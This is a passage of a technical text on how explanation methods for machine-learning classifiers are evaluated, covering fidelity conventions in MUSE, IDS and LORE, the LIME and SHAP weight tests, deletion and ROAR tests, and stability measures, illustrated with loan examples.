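In their experiments with MUSE, Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the share of cases in the whole dataset to which the explanation and the black box give the same label. A MUSE explanation always produces a label. If several rules apply to a case, it uses the one that agrees with the black box most often. If no rule applies, it assigns the label that the black box gives most often to the training cases that no rule covers.

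IDS instead falls back on the most common true class in the whole training set. Lakkaraju and colleagues left the choice to the user, however, and suggested the rarest class for problems such as fraud detection, where a missed case is costly.

For the loan rule, the fallback label applies to 75 of the 100 applicants. The black box predicts repayment for 36 of them and default for 39, so MUSE's convention labels all 75 as defaulters. IDS's convention labels the same 75 as repayers, because 65 of the 100 applicants actually repay.

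| Treatment of the 75 uncovered applicants | Agreement with the black box | Agreement with true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 24 of 25 (96%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Predict default (MUSE's convention) | 63 of 100 (63%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Predict repayment (IDS's convention) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |
| Count them as failures | 24 of 100 (24%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The same rule and black box can therefore yield a fidelity anywhere from 24 to 96 percent. MUSE's convention gives higher fidelity than IDS's but much lower accuracy, because each takes its fallback from a different reference label. Under IDS's convention, every applicant gets "repayment" whether or not the rule applies, so deleting the rule would leave the score at 60 percent.

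The fallback matters much less when an explanation covers nearly every case. In the 2019 experiments, the rules of both MUSE and IDS covered 95 to 98 percent of cases, so the choice of fallback could change fidelity by at most five percentage points. In the 2016 experiments, the fallback or the tie-break decided 14 to 22 percent of cases. A single anchor typically covers a small minority of the test cases, so its fidelity over the whole dataset would mostly measure the fallback.

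The fidelity that Lakkaraju and colleagues plotted is also not quite the quantity that MUSE optimises. The search uses a count called disagreement:

disagreement(R) = sum, over the rules in R, of the number of cases that satisfy the rule but get a different label from the black box

The formula for disagreement skips cases that no rule covers and counts a case twice if two wrong rules apply to it, although the paper's text describes the result as the number of cases on which the explanation and the black box differ. The loan rule has a disagreement of 1, but with MUSE's fallback it would mislabel 37 applicants. An explanation with no rules would have a disagreement of 0, which is why MUSE's objective needs a separate reward for covering cases. The sum's mathematical advantage is that each rule adds a fixed amount to it. The proof that MUSE's search reaches at least about a fifth of the best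 possible objective value relies on this kind of structure.

Some recent work on rule-based surrogates drops the fallback. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026), an input that no rule covers counts as a failure of the surrogate and triggers an update of its rules. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) reports precision for the cases that the rules cover, and an F1 score that also falls when coverage is poor. On a dataset of home-equity credit lines, a limited selection of anchors averaged a precision of 0.80 but an F1 of 0.56. With no limit on the number of rules, both scores were 0.89, but there were 68 rules instead of 14. Reporting both scores shows how much of a low score comes from missing rules and how much from wrong ones, which a fallback conceals.

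### How LORE generates neighbours

A local explanation makes no promise about the whole dataset, so it seems fairer to score it near the input it explains. But there may be few real cases nearby, and LORE manufactures its own. For an input x, Guidotti and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that works as follows:

1. It starts with 500 identical copies of x.
2. It gives each candidate z a fitness score: one point if the black box makes the same decision for z as for x, plus 1 − d(x, z), minus one point if z is an exact copy of x. Here d is a distance between 0 and 1, based on mismatches for categories and on Euclidean distance for numbers.
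3. It selects the fittest candidates and lets some of them swap feature values with each other. One child might combine one parent's age with the other's loan amount.
4. It replaces some values with random ones, drawn from the way each feature is distributed in the test set.
5. After ten generations it returns the fittest candidates.

An exact copy of x scores 1, a very close neighbour with the same decision scores almost 2, and a neighbour with the opposite decision scores less than 1. The algorithm then runs a second time with the first term reversed, so that candidates score higher when the black box makes the opposite decision. LORE fits its tree to the neighbours from both runs.

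The aim is to place many points where the decision changes. If a lender's black box refuses nearly everyone who resembles a certain applicant, random sampling around her would produce mostly refusals. A tree could fit those points by always predicting refusal, but it would contain no information about what separates her from applicants who get the loan.

### Fidelity, l-fidelity and hit

Guidotti and colleagues score the tree on three sets of inputs. Their fidelity score compares the tree with the black box on the neighbours used to train the tree. L-fidelity ("l" for local) uses only the neighbours that satisfy the rule in the explanation. Hit uses only the explained input x, and is 1 if the tree and the black box agree on x and 0 otherwise. The average hit over many explained inputs is the percentage on which the two agree.

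Fidelity and l-fidelity are F1 scores, which differ slightly from percentages of agreement even for a single rule. If the 25 applicants covered by the loan rule were LORE's neighbours, the rule would agree with the black box on 96 percent of them, and this would be its precision. Its recall would be 100 percent, because it predicts repayment for everyone it covers and so misses none of the applicants in that group who the black box predicts will repay. The l-fidelity would be the harmonic mean of the two, about 98 percent.

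The researchers also fitted a single global tree to the black box's labels for the whole test set, to show that local trees are better. The scores below are averages over several black boxes.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Hit | Fidelity (F1) | L-fidelity (F1) | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | LORE's local trees | 0.942 | 0.992 | 0.937 | 4.7 |
| Compas | One global tree | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.857 | 12 |
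| German | LORE's local trees | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.920 | 5.0 |
| German | One global tree | 0.880 | 0.571 | 0.824 | 6 |

On german, the bank-credit data, LORE has a fidelity of 0.988 and the global tree 0.571, but their hit scores differ by only 4.5 points.

Most of that discrepancy comes from how the scores are computed. The global tree's hit and fidelity both describe the same test customers, about 200 of them, so 0.880 is the share on which it agrees with the black box and 0.571 is the F1 score for the same predictions. This can easily happen when one class is rare. Suppose that the tree and the black box both put 16 customers in the rarer class, both put 160 in the other, and disagree about 24, with 12 errors in each direction. They agree on 176 of 200, or 88 percent. But the tree finds only 16 of the 28 customers that the black box put in the rarer class, and only 16 of the 28 it puts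 there itself are right, so F1 is 0.571. (The published figures are averages, so these counts are only an illustration.)

LORE's 0.988 doesn't have this problem, because its artificial neighbours are split about evenly between the two decisions. The two fidelity scores are F1 on a balanced artificial set and F1 on an unbalanced real one, so the gap between them is weak evidence of which tree is better. Hit is the fairer comparison, since it applies the same formula to the same customers. LORE's small lead on hit is believable because, if anything, the measure favours the global tree, which trained on those customers, while LORE's fitness function penalises copies of the customer it is explaining.

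On the german dataset, LORE's trees almost perfectly match the black box on the neighbours they were trained on, but for 7.5 percent of customers the tree disagrees with the black box's decision about the customer. LORE takes the rule's conclusion from the tree, so each of these customers would receive a reason for a decision that the black box didn't make.

The average l-fidelity of 0.920 can mislead in a similar way, because it doesn't describe a typical rule. Most rules match the black box almost perfectly on the neighbours they cover, and a few fail almost completely. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.26, and the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.27, so nearly all the scores must be close to either 1 or 0.

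Guidotti and colleagues applied the same kind of test to LORE's counterfactual rules, which state what would have to change for the opposite decision. They changed each input as little as the rule allowed and checked whether the black box changed its decision as the tree predicted. It did so only 58.8 percent of the time, averaged over all datasets and black boxes, while fidelity was 0.993. An applicant who followed LORE's advice would often be refused again, and the fidelity score does not measure this.

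### Training points and unseen inputs

LORE's fidelity is high partly because each tree is scored on the same neighbours it was fitted to. A tree with a separate leaf for every neighbour would score 100 percent however badly it predicted the black box's output elsewhere. LORE's trees are too shallow to memorise a thousand neighbours, but they can still fit chance patterns in the sample. Guidotti and colleagues found on the german dataset that the number of neighbours affected the hit rate but not fidelity. Fidelity is therefore not a good guide to how many neighbours to use, because it can stay flat while the explanations get better or worse on the inputs that matter.

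The researchers compared LORE with four simpler ways of generating neighbours and scored each tree on the neighbours that had trained it, so each method was tested on different data. One baseline took the 100 nearest real test cases, added random ones, and duplicated cases until the two decisions were balanced. Its fidelity was lower than LORE's (0.965 against 0.993), but its hit rate was slightly higher (0.968 against 0.962). The paper states that LORE beat all the other generators, which is true of fidelity but not of hit rate.

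The usual remedy is to score the surrogate on data it has not seen. *ReasonX* (2026) does this for a depth-three tree that imitates a boosted-tree model predicting whether people earn over $50,000. The tree agrees with the model on 92.1 percent of a held-out dataset. This is lower than LORE's 0.99, but comparing the two directly would be unfair to ReasonX, because its score is the plain share of unseen cases on which the model agrees with one small tree that has to describe it everywhere.

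Burger distinguishes the distribution used to fit a surrogate from the one used to evaluate it, and shows that testing on fresh points from the first can still hide errors. He trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and chose 50 locations where the network was almost undecided. Around each one he drew 3,000 random points to fit a logistic surrogate and another 4,500 to test it. He then measured the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities, where lower is better. It was 0.0536 over the full test neighbourhoods, but about twice as high, 0.1094, within a distance of 0.3 from the location being explained.

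Errors near the centre barely affect the overall score because so few points fall there. With Burger's sampling, in which each coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 1, only about 4 percent of the points are within 0.3 of the centre. The average therefore depends almost entirely on inputs further away, even though a local explanation is meant to describe what happens close by. Hit avoids this problem because it is measured at a single point, but it gives no information about the surroundings.

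Artificial neighbours may also be impossible. In another of Burger's experiments, on five numerical features from the adult census data, adding independent Gaussian noise to real people produced impossible values, such as a negative capital gain, in 72.9 percent of cases. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2 percent. Most of a surrogate's fidelity score on such a sample would come from people who can't exist. LORE draws replacement values from each feature's observed distribution, which should avoid most negative capital gains, but it can still produce combinations that no real applicant has.

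### Class imbalance

When a black box gives nearly everyone the same label, an explanation can reach high fidelity by always predicting that label. For example, if a lender's black box predicts repayment for 95 of 100 applicants, the rule "predict repayment for everyone" would have a fidelity of 95 percent but explain nothing about the other five predictions.

A simple safeguard is to report how much better the surrogate does than a constant answer. Burger's skill score is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's disagreement with the black box to that of a reference prediction. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a surrogate that is no better than the reference. With MUSE's fallback, the loan rule disagrees with the black box on 37 applicants, while "repayment for everyone" disagrees on 40. The rule's skill is therefore 1 − 37/40, or 0.075, even though it agrees with the black box 63 percent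 of the time. In the crescent experiment, where the reference was a constant probability, average skill was 0.742 over whole neighbourhoods but 0.258 near the explained locations.

Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction. It subtracts the agreement expected if the surrogate assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, then rescales the result so that perfect agreement is 1. The loan rule with MUSE's fallback predicts repayment for 25 percent of applicants and default for 75 percent, while the black box's shares are 60 and 40 percent. Chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 45 percent, so kappa is (63 − 45)/(100 − 45), about 0.33. With IDS's fallback kappa is zero, because a surrogate that always gives the same answer never beats chance. The two conventions therefore differ by about 0.33 in kappa, although their fidelity differs by only three percentage points. For the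 same reason, kappa can miss high agreement. It would be zero on the 25 covered applicants, where the rule always predicts repayment and agrees with the black box 96 percent of the time.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a faithful surrogate to reach a kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out data. The models studied are large networks that make predictions from tables, and the surrogates are short descriptions of how they compute an answer, not if-then rules. The paper also requires the surrogate's accuracy on true outcomes to be within three percentage points of the model's. Neither requirement can replace the other, because two predictors can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different cases.

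Fidelity can also be reported for each class, a variant that *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lists for imbalanced data. With MUSE's fallback, the loan rule matches the black box for 24 of the 60 predicted repayers (40 percent) and 39 of the 40 predicted defaulters (97.5 percent). With IDS's fallback, it matches for all of the predicted repayers and none of the predicted defaulters. These per-class figures are easier to interpret than the overall scores of 63 and 60 percent, and they show clearly that neither version describes the black box well.

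### The same answers from different features

A surrogate can agree with the black box on every output without using the same information. If a black box approved loans only for applicants with incomes over 40,000, and those same applicants were the only ones who owned cars, a rule about cars would match its decisions as often as a rule about income. But a applicant with a lower income who bought a car to get a loan would still be rejected.

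A real example comes from Müller and colleagues' experiments with CFIRE, their method for building a global set of rules out of local feature weights, which can come from different explainers. For one neural network that predicts whether people will donate blood, they built one rule set from LIME's weights and another from those of Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the network's gradients. Measured against the network's predictions, the LIME set had a precision of 0.911 and an F1 of 0.899, and the Integrated Gradients set had 0.904 and 0.895. But to predict that someone will not donate, the LIME set uses only the amount of blood given so far, while the Integrated Gradients set uses only the time since the last donation and the time since the first. Fidelity gives almost no reason to prefer one set, yet a reader would form quite different beliefs about the network depending on which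 one they saw.

The two rule sets could both be reasonable descriptions, since people who have given a lot of blood have usually been donors for a long time. But they can't both be correct lists of the features the network relies on.

Burger found something similar for LIME's feature weights when explaining a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the adult data. Varying how LIME drew its artificial inputs changed the weights, but did not comparably change how much the surrogates disagreed with the forest on held-out inputs. Researchers also study open language models as stand-ins for closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that neither matching predictions nor matching internal mechanisms implies that the two models have the same feature attributions.

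Researchers can test directly whether a surrogate reaches its outputs in the same way as the black box, but few do. Dembinsky and colleagues found only three publications that check this, and 34 that compare the two models' outputs. One approach is to run SHAP on both models and count how many of the top features they share. Another is to compare the smallest input changes that would flip each model's decision. The tabular-model study intervenes on the black box itself, disabling everything except the components named in the surrogate and checking whether the two models still agree. That requires access to the black box's internals, which users of LIME or LORE may not have. LIME's own test measures recall, the share of the features used by a simple model that the explanation recovers. This checks the features directly, but it only works when they are known in advance.

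### Agreement as a necessary check

Fidelity is still useful because low fidelity can rule out an explanation, even though high fidelity can't confirm one. If a surrogate predicts that the black box will refuse an applicant whom it in fact accepts, the surrogate's reason for the refusal cannot be the reason for the black box's decision. Müller and colleagues defend their use of precision on the grounds that a valid explanation has to agree with the black box's output. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* goes further, requiring that an explanation capture the relationships the model has learned, and warns that explanations that don't risk misleading their users. Agreement on outputs is only part of that requirement, but it is the part that anyone with query access can check.

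Fidelity must be measured on the inputs that the explanation is supposed to describe. A LORE tree is not meant to describe the whole dataset, so poor agreement with the model there is not a failure, but disagreement on the input being explained always is. The hit score tests only that input, which makes it the least demanding of the LORE scores and the hardest to excuse failing.

*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) presents ILLUME, a method that accepts an explanation only if the surrogate predicts the black box's label for that input. Otherwise, it borrows the explanation of a similar case to which both the black box and the surrogate assign that label. The paper calls this "perfect fidelity". Users are not given reasons for decisions the black box didn't make, but the procedure guarantees a hit rate of 100 percent, so that rate can't count as evidence that ILLUME's surrogate is better than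 LORE's. The share of cases that needed a borrowed explanation would be more informative.

Recent papers define fidelity differently. CFIRE computes precision and F1 using the black box's predictions on test data, and ReasonX's fidelity is the share of matching predictions on held-out data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity on neighbours generated around the explained input, using R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the surrogate accounts for. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average loss between the surrogate's predictions and the black box's, so lower values are better and zero is perfect. The paper itself calls this somewhat paradoxical.

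Bobek and Mozolewski (2026) depart even further from the usual meaning in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*. Their "predictive fidelity" is an F1 score between the predictions of a set of local rules and the "ground-truth labels". Those labels would normally be the true outcomes, so the score would measure accuracy. But they also write that each rule scores 100 percent on the input it was made for. If the labels are true outcomes, this can hold only where the black box is right, because a rule that matches a wrong prediction is also wrong.

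## Tests for the feature weights of LIME and SHAP

Precision and fidelity both compare predicted classes, and a list of feature weights doesn't include a class. Suppose an explainer is applied to one of the 25 applicants covered by the loan rule and returns these weights towards repayment: 0.40 for her income, 0.20 for having no past default, and 0.05 for her age. The weights alone don't determine whether they also apply to a man who earns 35,000, or which class they would predict for him. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, likewise calls LIME's local coverage "not entirely clear".

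Measuring the coverage and precision of LIME or SHAP weights requires first deciding which inputs the weights apply to and how to turn them into a prediction, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they compared LIME with anchors.

Other tests examine the weights themselves. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 papers and identifies three ways to check whether an explanation picks out the features a model uses. Researchers compare the explanation with a model simple enough to read, alter the features and see how the prediction changes, or compare the explanation with exact Shapley values. The LIME paper used the first method, and the SHAP paper used the other two.

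### LIME's local fit and its recall of known features

LIME fits its linear model to altered copies of the input x by looking for the weights that minimise

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the black box's probability for the copy z, z′ is a string of ones and zeros marking which parts remain, and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction from that string. D is a distance, and σ controls how quickly a copy's influence fades as that distance grows. A copy at distance σ counts 37 percent as much as the original, and one at twice that distance counts about 2 percent as much. To keep the list short, LIME first selects a fixed number of features with a lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero. It then fits the weights of the selected features by least squares.

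Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the lists were right by using models whose important features they knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and restricted them to at most 10 features for any one review. LIME listed 10 words for each of the 400 test reviews in each dataset. Recall was the share of the words used by the model that were also on LIME's list, so seven out of eight gave 87.5 percent.

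LIME's average recall was over 90 percent for both kinds of model on both datasets. The two main alternatives did worse. One fitted a smooth approximation to the whole model and picked the words with the steepest gradients. The other, a greedy method, removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed. The greedy method did especially badly on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect.

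Recall does not depend on the size, sign or order of the weights. If the black box uses income, past default and age, as in the loan example, an explanation with weights of −0.05, 0.20 and 0.40 also has a recall of 100 percent, though the applicant would conclude from it that her income counted against her. Listing features that the model does not use does not lower recall either. If a model uses four words and the explanation lists ten, at least six are wrong, but recall can still be 100 percent.

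Velmurugan and colleagues call this the "glass box" method and consider it impractical in practice, because a model that readable needs no explainer. High recall on a ten-word decision tree is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence of how well an explainer works on a forest of a thousand trees.

### A simulated choice between two classifiers

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations could reveal that a model relied on misleading features. They added 10 artificial features to the review data. Each looked informative in the training and validation data, where it appeared in 10 percent of the reviews in one class and 20 percent in the other, but was useless in the test data, where it appeared in 10 percent of the reviews in each class.

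They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5, so the validation scores could not be used to pick the better one. A simulated user read some explanations for each forest and marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy. The user then counted how many validation predictions depended on the marked features and chose the forest with fewer such predictions.

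Across 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the greedy method did. LIME also did much better when its selection procedure picked a varied set of explanations than when they were picked at random, especially when the user saw only a few.

Unlike recall, this test partly depends on the size and sign of the weights. With LIME, the simulated user distrusts a prediction if the linear model's answer changes when the marked features are removed. Ribeiro and colleagues also used this policy in a trust experiment scored by F1. The greedy method has no weights, so the user distrusts every prediction whose explanation contains a marked feature. Some of LIME's lead may therefore come from its more lenient policy, which doesn't reject a prediction over a feature that barely mattered.

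### SHAP's estimates and exact Shapley values

An exact Shapley value requires the black box's output for every subset of features. That means 1,024 subsets for 10 features and about 10³⁰ for 100, so SHAP usually has to estimate. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression would produce Shapley values if it had no penalty for complexity and weighted the altered copies by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

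where M is the number of features, k is how many of them are present in the copy, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With 10 features, a copy with one or nine present gets a weight of 0.1, and a copy with five present gets about 0.0014. LIME's own formula gives little weight to a copy with only one feature left, because it is so far from the original. The version of SHAP that uses this regression is called Kernel SHAP.

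Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For a single input to each tree, they tracked the estimated weight of one feature as the number of queries to the tree grew, repeating the estimate 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries to reach a given accuracy than Shapley sampling, an older method that estimates each feature's value separately. The paper shows the reduction as curves and doesn't give a single figure for it. LIME's estimates could converge to values quite different from the exact Shapley values.

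The comparison with Shapley sampling is fair, since both methods estimate the same quantity and one needs fewer queries to do it. LIME estimates a different quantity. More queries bring it closer to its own weighted fit, and the difference between that fit and the Shapley values isn't an error in LIME. Lundberg and Lee argue separately that Shapley values are preferable because LIME's weights can violate the conditions that uniquely determine them, but the experiment with the trees doesn't test that argument.

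LIME and SHAP can give the same feature very different weights because LIME estimates the effect of small changes to a case, while SHAP compares the case with a background, such as the average case. Suppose that a black box decides loans solely by whether income is above 40,000, and that an applicant earns 90,000. If all the artificial neighbours drawn by LIME also earn more than 40,000, varying her income doesn't change the decision, so LIME gives it a weight close to zero. If the average applicant earns 35,000, SHAP gives her income a large weight. Velmurugan and colleagues found that evaluations generally ignore this difference in aims.

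### Masking pixels to turn an 8 into a 3

Lundberg and Lee also ran a test that didn't use Shapley values as the correct answer. They took a neural network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used each explainer to estimate which pixels led it to classify an image as an 8 instead of a 3. They then masked the 20 percent of pixels that the explainer ranked as most likely to switch the prediction to 3, and measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds between the two digits. A bigger shift towards 3 means that the explainer found pixels with more influence on the network's prediction.

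Over 20 random images, SHAP produced larger shifts than LIME and the original version of another method, DeepLIFT. So did a version of DeepLIFT revised to approximate Shapley values better. Lundberg and Lee concluded that better estimates of Shapley values help. The evidence is modest, because they tested only one network, one pair of digits and 20 images. They also ran LIME on single pixels instead of its usual patches, although they made that change to improve its performance. The choice of digits helps the test, because an 8 with its left side erased looks like a 3, whereas most masked inputs look unlike anything in the model's training data.

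### Deleting features one at a time

The MNIST experiment masks all the chosen pixels at once. A deletion test masks features gradually:

1. Rank the features by weight.
2. Replace the top feature with an uninformative value and record the black box's new probability for the original class.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the probabilities and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a constant probability of 1 would have an area of 1.

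If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area is small. An insertion test starts from the replaced values and restores the top features first, so a large area is better.

Suppose the black box gives the loan applicant a 0.90 probability of repayment. Replacing her income of 60,000 with 30,000 lowers the probability by 0.40, replacing her clean record with a past default lowers it by 0.20, and replacing her age of 45 with 25 lowers it by 0.05. One explainer ranks the features as income, default, age, which is the right order for these replacements. Another ranks them as age, default, income. The last two columns repeat the test with a replacement income of 45,000, which the lender might get by using an average raised by a few rich applicants. That replacement doesn't change the probability if the black box treats all incomes above 40,000 alike.

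| Features replaced | Income first (30,000) | Age first (30,000) | Income first (45,000) | Age first (45,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Two | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Three | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Area | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

With a replacement income of 30,000, the ranking that puts income first scores clearly better than the one that puts age first, and a random order would average 0.575. With 45,000, the age-first ranking scores better, and the income-first ranking does slightly worse than the random average of 0.775. Both tests use the same explanations and the same black box.

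Unlike recall, a deletion test checks the order of the features, but it ignores the size of the weights. Weights of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01 would give the same curve as 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a measure called infidelity, which also checks size and sign. It applies random changes to the input, uses the weights to predict how much the output will change, and averages the squared error. If an explainer gave income a weight of 0.90, removing income should lower the probability by 0.90. It actually falls by 0.40, so the squared error is 0.25. But the result again depends on which changes the tester draws.

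### Inputs that the model has never seen

Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job. If the prediction then drops, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the input pixels with a constant, the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. When they trained the network again on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53 percent, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input.

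The proposed remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the features ranked highest, trains new models on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. It was also tested on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative. When features were deleted without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even for the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features first. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features began to be deleted.

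ROAR takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every method and level of deletion. It also tests retrained models instead of the one being explained. If a lender's black box relies on income, and job title carries the same information, a retrained model could switch to job title and lose no accuracy. Income would then appear unimportant under ROAR, even though it decided the applicant's case.

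Choosing a better replacement value doesn't fully solve the problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, for images, the replacements that remove the most information also push the input away from realistic data fastest. Papers on tabular data use various replacements. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) fills deleted features with random draws from a standard normal distribution, regardless of the values that remain. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains a language model that reads each table row as text, so it can delete an entry without choosing a substitute. On census and heart-disease records, deleting entries in TabSHAP's order sharply reduced the model's confidence. The paper compares this order with a random one and with a SHAP ranking computed for a different model, a set of boosted trees. Beating the SHAP ranking is weak evidence,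 since a ranking that is right for the trees may not be right for the language model.

### Feature-weight tests on tables

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) ran LIME, Kernel SHAP and a simple method, feature ablation, on 32 datasets. Ablation replaces each feature with its average and uses the resulting change in the prediction as that feature's weight. One of their measures was the correlation between the weights and the changes in prediction when features are perturbed, where 1 is best. For cases that every model got right, the averages for models grouped by accuracy were 0.81 to 0.94 for ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME.

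Pereira and colleagues point out that ablation scores so well because it computes its weights in much the same way as the measure tests them. On a deletion test, the three methods scored almost the same. For the least accurate models, for example, LIME averaged 0.632, Kernel SHAP 0.634 and ablation 0.635. LIME's poor correlations may be partly due to its settings, since it used 200 samples per explanation and a very narrow neighbourhood, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had used 15,000 samples in 2016.

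*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tested the order and size of the weights separately, on models that predict house prices and wine quality. The study shifted each feature by the same amount and compared the resulting changes in the prediction with the weights. For order, the rank correlation was 0.626 for SHAP and 0.711 for LIME on houses, but only 0.290 and 0.313 on wine. For size, the test was whether the ratio between the two largest weights roughly matched the ratio between those two features' effects on the prediction. The ratios failed to match in 51 percent of cases for SHAP and 33 percent for LIME on houses, and in about 70 percent for both on wine.

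These results are a good reason not to treat a feature with a weight of 0.40 as twice as important as one with a weight of 0.20. They are less fair as a comparison of LIME and SHAP, because shifting a feature slightly tests what LIME is designed to measure. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP weight is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. So an applicant with average income gets a SHAP weight of zero for income, however strongly the model responds to income. SHAP would fail the test in this case, even though the weight is correct by SHAP's own definition.

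### LEAF's fidelity scores

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) presents LEAF, a tool that scores LIME and SHAP on the same measures. Local fidelity is an F1 score for how well the explanation's linear model agrees with the black box on artificial neighbours of the input. Local concordance is 1 minus the difference between the two models' outputs on the input itself, with the linear model using only the features shown to the user.

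In one of their examples, a random forest predicts whether someone is a frequent user of caffeine from 10 personality traits and similar features. For one person, with four features shown, LIME had a local fidelity of 0.762 and SHAP had 0.375. SHAP had the higher local concordance, at 0.949 compared with 0.78 for LIME. SHAP's weights would add up to exactly the forest's output if all 10 features were shown, but the top four add up to 0.67, while the forest's output is 0.72.

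LEAF draws its neighbours in the same way as LIME, so its local fidelity score tests LIME on the task LIME was fitted to do. Amparore and colleagues acknowledge this bias. SHAP is further disadvantaged because it doesn't produce a linear model for neighbours. LEAF constructs one by dividing each SHAP weight by the distance between the feature's value and its background value. If an applicant earns 41,000, the background income is 40,000 and income has a SHAP weight of 0.02, the slope is 0.02 per thousand. Income would then contribute 0.40 for a neighbour who earns 60,000. A low score for SHAP may be due more to this conversion than to any fault in its weights.

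### Whether a second run gives the same answer

Both methods rely on random sampling, so explaining the same prediction twice can give different weights. LEAF measures this with reiteration similarity. It runs the explainer many times on one input and compares the lists of features from each pair of runs, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Two lists of four features that share three score 3/5, or 0.6. The average over all pairs is the explainer's stability for that input. Like recall, this measure ignores the weights themselves.

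In the caffeine example, SHAP returned the same four features in all 50 runs, and LIME didn't. SHAP was stable because the example has few features. By default, the SHAP code evaluates a little over 2,000 subsets of features, enough to cover every subset of up to 11 features. With more features, it evaluates only a sample of the subsets. SHAP was also unstable on datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, and Amparore and colleagues concluded that it is not more stable than LIME in general.

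Recent results for SHAP are similarly mixed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports perfect stability on two datasets, Churn and Diabetes, where SHAP's output hardly varied between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran Kernel SHAP five times on each prediction of a neural network. The leading feature kept first place in about 96 to 97 percent of runs on German Credit and Diabetes, but in only 70.2 percent on a third dataset, GMSC. In the other runs, an applicant who asked for the main reason would have been given a different one. Sampling the background cases differently raised the GMSC figure to 80.3 percent.

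*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared the random variation between LIME runs with the effect of changing the data by grouping ages into bands. Two runs on unchanged data had a rank correlation of 0.944. Explanations with and without the bands had a rank correlation of at least 0.986, because those runs used the same random seed. A researcher who also changed the seed could easily mistake sampling noise for an effect of the bands.

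Stability is not evidence that the weights are right, since an explainer that gave the same list of features for every prediction would be perfectly stable. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious case in models that detect attacks on computer networks. Standard LIME was perfectly stable in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its artificial inputs could break the rules of network traffic, for example by having a maximum smaller than the average. When the researchers changed the sampling and repaired the inputs to follow the rules, average stability in those six cases fell from 1.0 to 0.575.

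The change also affected a test of whether LIME's weights matched the effect of replacing features with their averages. The correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 combinations. For the neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. This test also has a weakness, because replacing a yes-or-no field with its average gives it a fractional value, which no real network connection can have.

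## F1 and AUROC

F1 and AUROC measure how well predictions match a set of labels. Papers on explainers use them for different purposes because each paper chooses its own labels. One of LIME's experiments uses F1 to score a simulated user's decisions about which predictions to trust. LORE's experiments use it to score agreement with the black box. The IDS paper names both measures as tests of how well its rules predict what happened to real defendants, students and patients.

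### Both measures on the loan rule

F1 combines precision and recall for one class, called the positive class:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of positive cases the rule finds, FP the number of negative cases it wrongly includes, and FN the number of positive cases it misses.

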